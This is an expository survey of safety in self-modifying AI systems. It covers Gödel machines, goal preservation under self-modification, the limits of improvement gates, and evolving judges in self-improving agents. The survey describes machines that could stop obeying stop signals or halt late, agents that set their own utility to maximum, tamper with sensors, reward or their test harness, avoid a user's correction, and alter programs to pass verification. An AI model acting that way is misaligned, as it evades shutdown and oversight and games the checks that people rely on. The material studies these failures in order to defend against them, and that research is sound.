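Once the machine has a proof, switchprog may overwrite everything in memory, including the proof searcher, the axioms, the utility function and the target theorem, except a few areas reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. Schmidhuber gives the example of replacing axioms with theorems that follow from them. The machine can change its utility function or target theorem only if the new version is "provably better according to the *old*" one. This also answers the objection that the machine might adopt a bogus utility function with huge promised rewards, because it would first have to prove that doing so was useful according to its present one.

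The trusted base is therefore very small. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a safety rule stored inside such a program can never be fully secure, because the program can rewrite both the rule and the code that enforces it, so unconditional protection has to come from outside the program. Their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it shows which rewrites are possible, but not that a Gödel machine would make them. A Gödel machine judges each rewrite by its current goal, including any rewrite of the goal itself, and this protects the goal.

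### The price of a late halt

The controller's requirement R either holds or fails, but a utility function is a number to maximise, so somebody has to translate R into points before a Gödel machine can protect it. Suppose the controller's machine makes parts, and halting promptly after a stop signal spoils the part in progress, while halting late saves it. Let the utility be 1 point for each finished part, minus 100 points for each stop signal that the controller does not follow with a halt at the next step. A late halt then gains 1 point for the saved part and loses 100 for the missed stop.

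The two-step route to a late halt begins with Edit 2, which changes "at the next step" to "eventually". In the Gödel machine, this edit replaces the utility function with one that deducts points only if the controller never halts. The program stays the same at first, but it would judge its next rewrite by the new function, under which a late halt gains a point with no penalty. Under the present function, each of those late halts loses 99 points. If the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that the edit is worthwhile, so it never reaches the second step. It does not have to predict the late halts to reject the edit, because it makes an edit only if it can prove the edit worthwhile. Edit 4 also fails, because the present function still uses the old definition of "halt".

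Unlike an implication check, this standard allows the machine to give up a requirement if it can prove that the consequences are good. It also blocks some edits that only strengthen the specification. For example, a new rule that the machine must wait for a person before restarting would reduce the number of finished parts, so it would score lower under the present utility function.

The protection also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that leaving out the code for stop signals speeds up the machine enough to make one more part a day, and that a stop signal arrives once in 1,000 days on average. Ignoring stop signals then gains 1 point a day and loses an expected 0.1. The machine can prove the target theorem and will stop responding to the signal. Emergency requirements are especially vulnerable because they rarely affect the total.

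If the utility function counts only finished parts, it doesn't penalize violating R. The machine can immediately start halting late, and if some other check still enforces R, weakening R becomes worthwhile too. Under the relaxed target theorem, the machine could drop R even if it gained nothing from it.

The starting goal may also be too weak. If it deducts points only when the controller never halts, the machine can halt late without losing points or editing anything. Judging new goals by the current one would then block an engineer's correction, because the correction would lower the expected score.

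A gate that checks each new program only against the newest specification, like the one in OSFoundry, gives the current goal no role.

| Arrangement | Step 1: "next" becomes "eventually" | Step 2: halt late |
|---|---|---|
| Current goal judges, and a late halt costs 100 points | Rejected | Rejected |
| Current goal judges, but counts only finished parts | Accepted if it brings a gain | Accepted |
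| Current goal judges, but penalises only never halting | Not needed | Accepted |
| Gate uses only the newest specification | Accepted | Accepted |

### Three ways to value a change to oneself

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked when an agent would preserve its goal. Their idealised agents can adopt any utility function or policy (a rule for choosing actions) at any step. They compared three kinds of agent.

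| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its current or its future policy | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes |

In one example, a hedonistic agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 in every situation. Everitt and colleagues prove that entering the command is optimal for such an agent, because no goal is easier to meet. This is the numerical equivalent of replacing a specification with "true", and a gate that uses only the newest specification creates the same incentive.

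The ignorant agent makes a subtler mistake, which matches the first step towards a late halt. It assumes that it will go on acting as it does now however it changes its goal, when in fact the new goal will determine its later actions. Given Edit 2, it would predict that the controller still halts promptly and see no reason to object.

Only the realistic agent reliably preserves its goal. If its first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by that function in the situations that actually arise. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so a successor that would act worse after any observation has a lower expected value than the current policy, and the agent does not choose it. Hibbard (2011) had already shown this in *Model-based Utility Functions* for agents that change themselves only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem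 also covers changes that leave expected value the same, which the relaxed target theorem allows.

The theorem assumes that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility depend directly on its modifications. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how this assumption can fail. For example, an agent might change its goal to convince others that it will cooperate, a reason unrelated to the old goal's merits.

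The same paper describes an agent that is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the mistake. A realistic agent avoids the user and collects rocks, which is the drawback of a goal that resists change.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that their chess agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. Similarly, if the controller loses points only when a motion sensor registers a late halt, it could block the sensor without changing its goal.

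Finally, the theorem needs a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider agents whose choices may be worse than the best by up to ε. These agents discount the future, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. A small error today can therefore lead to a much larger loss later. By step t the loss can reach ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the maximum, the bound reaches the maximum after about 460 steps. This is a worst case, and errors in an agent's beliefs or utility function alone do not grow this way. The argument does not apply directly to a Gödel machine, which acts only on proofs and whose typical utility function has no discounting. It is more worrying for designs that accept approximate evidence.

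### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

The insistence on proof has a cost, since a Gödel machine must pass over any improvement it cannot prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that no automatic gate can avoid mistakes of both kinds. They use a very simple score. J(p) is 1 if the program p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and it is 0 otherwise. A gate V receives the current program p and a candidate q, and must always finish with a decision. Ideally, it would accept q exactly when J(q) > J(p). The proof that it cannot takes four steps:

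1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that runs V on p and on q itself. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1. A standard theorem by Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text like this.
3. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0, and V has accepted something that is not an improvement.
4. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1, and V has rejected a genuine improvement.

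As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their version has the advantage of explicitly constructing q, the candidate that the gate gets wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, because a deterministic program could calculate the gate's acceptance probabilities and use them to decide. Hiding the gate's code would stop a proposer from writing q, but the gate would still be wrong about q. Their theorem does not cover gates that consult a person.

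### A rising score and a falling one

Moser and colleagues recover a reliable gate by limiting the number of candidates it tests and running each one for at most T steps, so the gate can measure a bounded score directly. The program q is then harmless, because it needs more than T steps to run the gate and therefore scores 0.

However, the bounded score can rise while real performance falls. Suppose the bounded score counts how many of six tasks a program solves within T steps, while the true score counts how many it ever solves. The first program solves all six, but none within T steps. Each update lets the program solve one more task within T steps but leaves it unable to solve another at all.

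| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update even though each one makes the program worse. With 2k tasks, the bounded score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This can happen without cheating or self-reference. The bounded score was a weak specification from the start and nobody weakened it further, so comparing its old and new versions would find nothing. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-evaluating programs with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss in this example.

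### Safe gates that reject good changes

The theorem shows that no gate can avoid both kinds of mistake, but avoiding one kind is easy. A gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that requires a valid proof of improvement never accepts one either, provided its axioms are true, and it is more useful, although it will miss infinitely many improvements.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes a gate for neural networks. It accepts a change to a network's parameters only if the change is smaller than m/L, where m is the network's safety margin and L limits how quickly its behaviour can change with its parameters. An accepted change therefore cannot use up the margin. Many larger changes are also safe, but the gate rejects them without checking them further. In a test on the language model GPT-2, it accepted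 35.2% of the safe changes, and its guarantee against accepting unsafe ones depended on an estimate of L.

An implication check on the controller's specification avoids the theorem because it only tests whether one given formula implies another, not whether a program is an improvement. A temporal formula over a finite set of signals cannot run the gate and do the opposite, as q does, and the procedure described in the last section always finishes with a correct answer. Contracts about numbers and lists of unlimited size are harder. No procedure can settle every implication between them, so a gate that requires a proof may reject some harmless edits, leaving the old contract in force.

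## Self-modifying agents with fixed and with replaceable judges

Working self-modifying agents usually accept a change because it raises a measured score, whereas the original Gödel machine required a proof. The program that produces the score, here called the judge, therefore serves as the specification. Of two systems from the summer of 2026, one keeps the judge in the trusted base, where agents cannot change it, and the other replaces it from time to time with a judge that evolved alongside the agents.

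### A judge in the trusted base

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, a July paper, describes agents that can rewrite their proof workflow, prompts and tools, while Lean and the scoring program stay fixed. The first agent was deliberately simple. It asked a language model for one proof and checked it once. In each of 15 generations, the system added at most three new versions, and agents with higher scores were more likely to become parents.

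A rewritten agent's code runs close to the code that scores it, so the fixed part of the system ignores the agent's own reports of success. Like the graders in the proof projects, it reruns Lean on the original theorem statement and rejects unfinished steps. It also rejects commands that could introduce a different theorem. The agent's code runs on a copy of the workspace, and the system reverts or rejects any change to protected files. These precautions seem justified by the results of *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit the published runs of five agent systems for integrity violations. The model reported at least one violation in 18.3% to 84.6% of iterations, depending on the system.

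A fixed judge can still be lenient. Several successful agents learned to try the Lean command that settles a finite question by running compiled code. The published rules of the agents' system ban unfinished proofs but do not mention this command, whereas *Vero*'s grader rejected many proofs for using it. The theorems are probably true, but the search seems to have found a shortcut that a stricter judge would have blocked.

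Another requirement was weak from the start. Each attempt had to record its mathematical structure, with at least one claim or lemma besides the theorem, but the quality of this record did not affect the score. In one agent's records, 173 items had a Lean proof and 958 were only labels. The agents often considered breaking a theorem into separately proved lemmas, and one of the strongest wrote out the fix this would need but skipped it. The best workflows wrote a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and tried again, which was sensible because only the finished theorem counted toward the score.

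### Harder problems under the same standard of proof

The agents could also influence which problems they faced. The system kept 76 problems in use at a time, at three levels of difficulty: easy lemmas, problems from the competition benchmark miniF2F, and harder ones from the Putnam, a university competition. After each generation it followed fixed rules:

1. If the best agent has solved 30% of the problems or less, keep the same set.
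2. Otherwise, retire up to six problems that every agent in that generation solved.
3. Replace each one with a problem from the next level if the best agent has solved at least 70% of the current level, and with one from the same level if not.
4. Run the best agent again on the new set to estimate how much harder it is.

So the agents' results affected which problems came next, but not what counted as a proof. A second run used the same 76 problems throughout. The paper compares agents from both runs on 244 problems held out from the search.

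| Agent | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent tested from the fixed-benchmark run | 32.0% |
| Best agent tested from the hardening-benchmark run | 45.1% |

The comparison uses one run of each kind, so it is hard to say how much of the gap would reappear if the runs were repeated. It also slightly favours the hardening benchmark, because the paper reports the best of nine agents from that run and the best of two from the other.

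An agent could solve all the new problems and fail a retired one, so a harder benchmark is not a stronger one in the sense used for specifications. Retiring a problem is like Edit 3, which deleted the controller's requirement R, because a later agent could lose the ability to solve that problem without lowering its score. Here the risk was small because every agent in the generation had solved the retired problems, and the held-out problems never changed.

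The fourth rule introduces a subtler error because it counts any drop in the best agent's score on new problems as added difficulty. If the agent solves 39% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the system multiplies later scores by 39/32, or about 1.22, to make them comparable with earlier ones. By the end of the run this factor had grown to 3.17. But the best agent probably ranks first partly through luck, so its score would tend to drop on a second run even if the problems were no harder, and the resulting errors would multiply from one update to the next. The held-out results do not use the factor.

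### Replacing the judge between epochs

Lean can check a proof, but it can't assess, for example, whether a scientific paper is good. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, June 2026, revised October) describes a system for such tasks in which the judge evolves too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version of the system contains agents that do the tasks, judges that grade their work, and an agent that edits the code of both.

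A fixed judge can stop being useful as the agent it judges improves. In one experiment, a writing agent improved until a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of its test papers. The reviewer could then no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one, just as good and bad controllers alike satisfy the specification "true".

The system changes judges in four steps:

1. Freeze one judge for a whole epoch, and use it to grade every agent.
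2. Meanwhile, test possible replacements on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, install the judge with the highest score on the anchor. In a tie, keep the current one.
4. After a replacement, delete every score that depended on the old judge, and grade saved work again when the search needs it.

The known answers come from human decisions for papers and mathematical proofs, and from running tests for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

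The third step scores judges cautiously, so that a judge cannot win through a few lucky answers. A judge that gets S examples right and F wrong is scored at the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), a distribution over its plausible accuracy. A judge with 5 right answers out of 5 scores about 0.61, while one with 90 out of 100 scores about 0.84.

The deletion in the fourth step prevents the system from mixing grades from two standards. The system keeps scores that did not depend on the judge, such as test results. When the researchers switched deletion off, replacing the judge hardly changed the ranking of agents, so the new judge had little influence on the search.

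### The result on DeepSWE

The evolved coding agent passed 23 of the 28 held-out DeepSWE tasks (82.1%), only two more than an agent from a similar search with fixed evaluation (75.0%). The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 68.8% at the same low reasoning effort. Both searches also ran tests on the code, and the evolving judge only added a second assessment.

That opinion may not have contributed much. The system replaced the judge 11 times, but it found the winning coder after the third replacement, and every judge except the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it graded. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that these earlier judges gave the search almost no signal. More plausibly, the system benefited because the coder and the judge shared much of their code, so work on one could improve the other. Of the accepted code changes, 83% affected both.

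### How much a replacement can lose

The rule for installing a judge comes with a guarantee. Let Q(e) be the score that judge e would get if the system measured its performance on the anchor exactly, and suppose that the system's estimate is always within η of Q. The new judge has the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

Each replacement can therefore lower the judge's score by at most twice the estimation error, η. If η is 0.02, one replacement can lower the score by at most 0.04, and five could lower it by up to 0.20, for example from 0.80 to 0.60.

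This worst case is hypothetical. It would require the system to overestimate each new judge by 0.02 when installing it, and then underestimate the same judge by 0.02 at the next comparison. In the DeepSWE run, the judge's cautious score on the anchor rose at each of the first three replacements, from 0.03 to 0.12, then to 0.19, and then to 0.22.

The possible loss adds up because the guarantee compares each judge only with its predecessor, as with the controller's deadline under a tolerant gate. The same remedy applies. If the first judge remains a candidate at every comparison, each new judge must match or beat the first judge's estimate, and the total loss cannot exceed 0.04 after any number of replacements. The Red Queen system seems to have something close to this protection, since it made 11 replacements with only eight different judges and so must have reinstalled some it had earlier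 removed.

An error of 0.02 is optimistic for a small anchor. The judge with 90 right answers out of 100 has a cautious score of 0.84, which is 0.06 below its actual success rate. However, the same caution lowers every candidate's score, so the loss in practice should usually be well below the bound.

*DecoEvo* (2026), another system that evolves its own grading criteria, requires a new version to improve on at least one audit measure by more than a set margin, but allows it to fall on the others by up to a fixed tolerance. Because each new version is compared with the current one, a tolerance of 0.02 would allow one measure to fall by 0.10 over five changes, even if every measurement were exact.

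### Errors outside the anchor

The Red Queen guarantee covers only the examples in the anchor. The anchor for judging papers consists of human-written papers, so it cannot expose a judge that is too lenient towards AI-written ones. The reviewer with the highest accuracy on human-written papers (88%) came from the search with fixed evaluation. It accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written ones.

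Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this by changing how they scored judges. After a judge was replaced, they collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later judges for rejecting them. Accepting good papers from the anchor made up half of the new score, rejecting bad ones made up a quarter, and rejecting the collected papers made up the remaining quarter.

The resulting judge accepted human and AI-written papers at similar rates, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, down from 84% for the previous judge. The simple guarantee does not apply across such a change, because the old and new judges were selected under different scoring rules. The possible loss becomes 2η + δ, where δ is the largest difference between the two rules' scores for any judge.

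This may well have been a good tradeoff, since the judge in this system mainly grades AI-written papers. But the rule also assumes that the old judge was wrong to accept the collected papers, and no human expert graded them.

### Grading one frozen set with both judges

When the agent and the judge both change, a higher score may mean that the agent has improved or that the judge has become more lenient. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, suggest telling these apart by saving earlier versions of the system and grading them with both the old and new judges under identical conditions. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) recommends that researchers record what changed in a judge, why, who authorised it, and the scores on a fixed reference before and after the change.

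As an invented example, suppose an old judge accepts 60% of an old agent's papers, and a new judge accepts 70% of a new agent's papers. The score has gone up by 10 points. Now let each judge grade both sets of papers:

| | Old judge accepts | New judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's papers | 60% | 80% |
| New agent's papers | 55% | 70% |

Both judges consider the new agent worse. The reported gain came entirely from the more lenient judge.

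Differences between real judges can be much larger. In the Red Queen experiments, four reviewers accepted 5%, 31%, 40% and 86% of the same 100 papers written by one evolved writer.

Grading a frozen set with both the old and new judges is a mutant comparison with judges in place of specifications. The faulty candidates are the mutants, and a judge kills one by rejecting it. Suppose a learned judge grades recordings of the controller, and the frozen set includes the three earlier mutants, which halt late, never halt, or pause instead of stopping. If the old judge rejects all three but the new judge accepts the one that halts late, the new judge misses the same mutant that the specification missed after Edit 2.

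This comparison is especially useful for learned judges. An implication check needs two formulas, but a learned judge may consist of a prompt, some code and a language model, which leaves a prover with no formulas to compare.

Iacob and colleagues made this kind of comparison after their DeepSWE search, using 337 patches that both the last judge and an earlier one had graded. The earlier judges had accepted 85% of the failing patches and the last judge accepted 19%, so the share of killed mutants rose from 15% to 81%. But the last judge also rejected 53% of the patches that passed the tests, up from 11%. The researchers used these figures to analyse the run, not to decide whether to install the judge. Adding the comparison to the gate should take fairly little effort, because the system already saves and regrades agents' work.

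The conditions for a fair mutant comparison still apply, so the agents must not choose the frozen set, and the gate should compare verdicts one by one.

For a formal specification, a lost kill always means a real loss, but a learned judge that changes its verdict may have corrected a mistake. Telling a correction from a loss requires an independent source of right answers. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that regrading earlier candidates makes scores comparable but does not validate the new criteria.

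### Agents under a contract that the user fixes

A system can also divide its criterion into a fixed part and a flexible part. In Banerjee, Xu and colleagues' *SEVerA* (2026), the user writes a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition, that every agent must satisfy on all valid inputs. A separate reward measures how well the agent does its job. The system may replace one agent with another to raise the reward, but only if the new agent provably meets the contract.

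The difficulty is that these agents call language models, whose outputs no one can predict. SEVerA handles this in four stages:

1. A planning model chooses which language-model calls the agent will need, and writes a local contract for each. At run time, a wrapper checks each output against its contract. If it cannot get an acceptable output, it returns a fallback that provably satisfies the contract.
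2. The planning model writes a program that uses these calls.
3. Dafny checks whether the local contracts are enough to prove the user's contract. If they are not, the planning model tries again.
4. The system trains the language models inside the program to earn a higher reward. Training cannot break the proof, because the wrappers enforce the local contracts whatever the models produce.

If the planning model writes local contracts that are too weak, the proof in the third stage fails. The local contracts therefore have the same protection as internal contracts in ordinary programs. The planning model cannot edit the user's contract.

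One of the contracts guards against tampering. It covers the task of adding annotations, such as loop invariants, so that a given Dafny program verifies. Earlier agents sometimes altered the program to make it easier to verify, so the user's postcondition requires the output to match the original apart from its annotations. A trusted comparison tool checks this match. Under this contract, SEVerA's agents verified 97.0% of the programs in one benchmark, compared with 86.9% for the best alternative.

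Banerjee and colleagues report no contract violations in any of their experiments, but the significance of this result depends on what each contract requires. In a task that turns word problems into mathematical expressions, the contract only requires a well-formed expression, while the reward encourages a correct one without guaranteeing it. SEVerA's agent answered 66.0% of the problems correctly, compared with 44.7% for the next best method of its kind. The remaining third of its answers were wrong but still satisfied the contract.

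### No vacuity or coverage checks on the criterion

None of these three systems checks its own criterion for vacuity or measures the criterion's coverage. The Lean system takes its theorem statements as given, so an agent could receive full credit for proving an empty theorem like the DLMF entry on Fresnel integrals. SEVerA proves that programs meet the user's contract, but does not check whether the contract omits something important.

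The Red Queen system comes closest, because its anchor includes bad examples that a judge should reject. For DeepSWE, the researchers chose failing patches that were nearly right, passing 91% of the tests on average. These patches are mutants that are hard to detect, and a judge that accepts them gets a lower score. This tests the judge against the anchor, but nothing in the system tests whether the anchor covers enough kinds of failure. The researchers found the gap for AI-written papers because they looked for it.

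Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a tool that uses mutants to choose a small set of acceptance tests for revised agents. On one coding agent, these tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's own tests. They also rejected 4.0% of the revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. A self-modifying agent would need some of the rejected behavioural changes, since it cannot improve without changing its behaviour.
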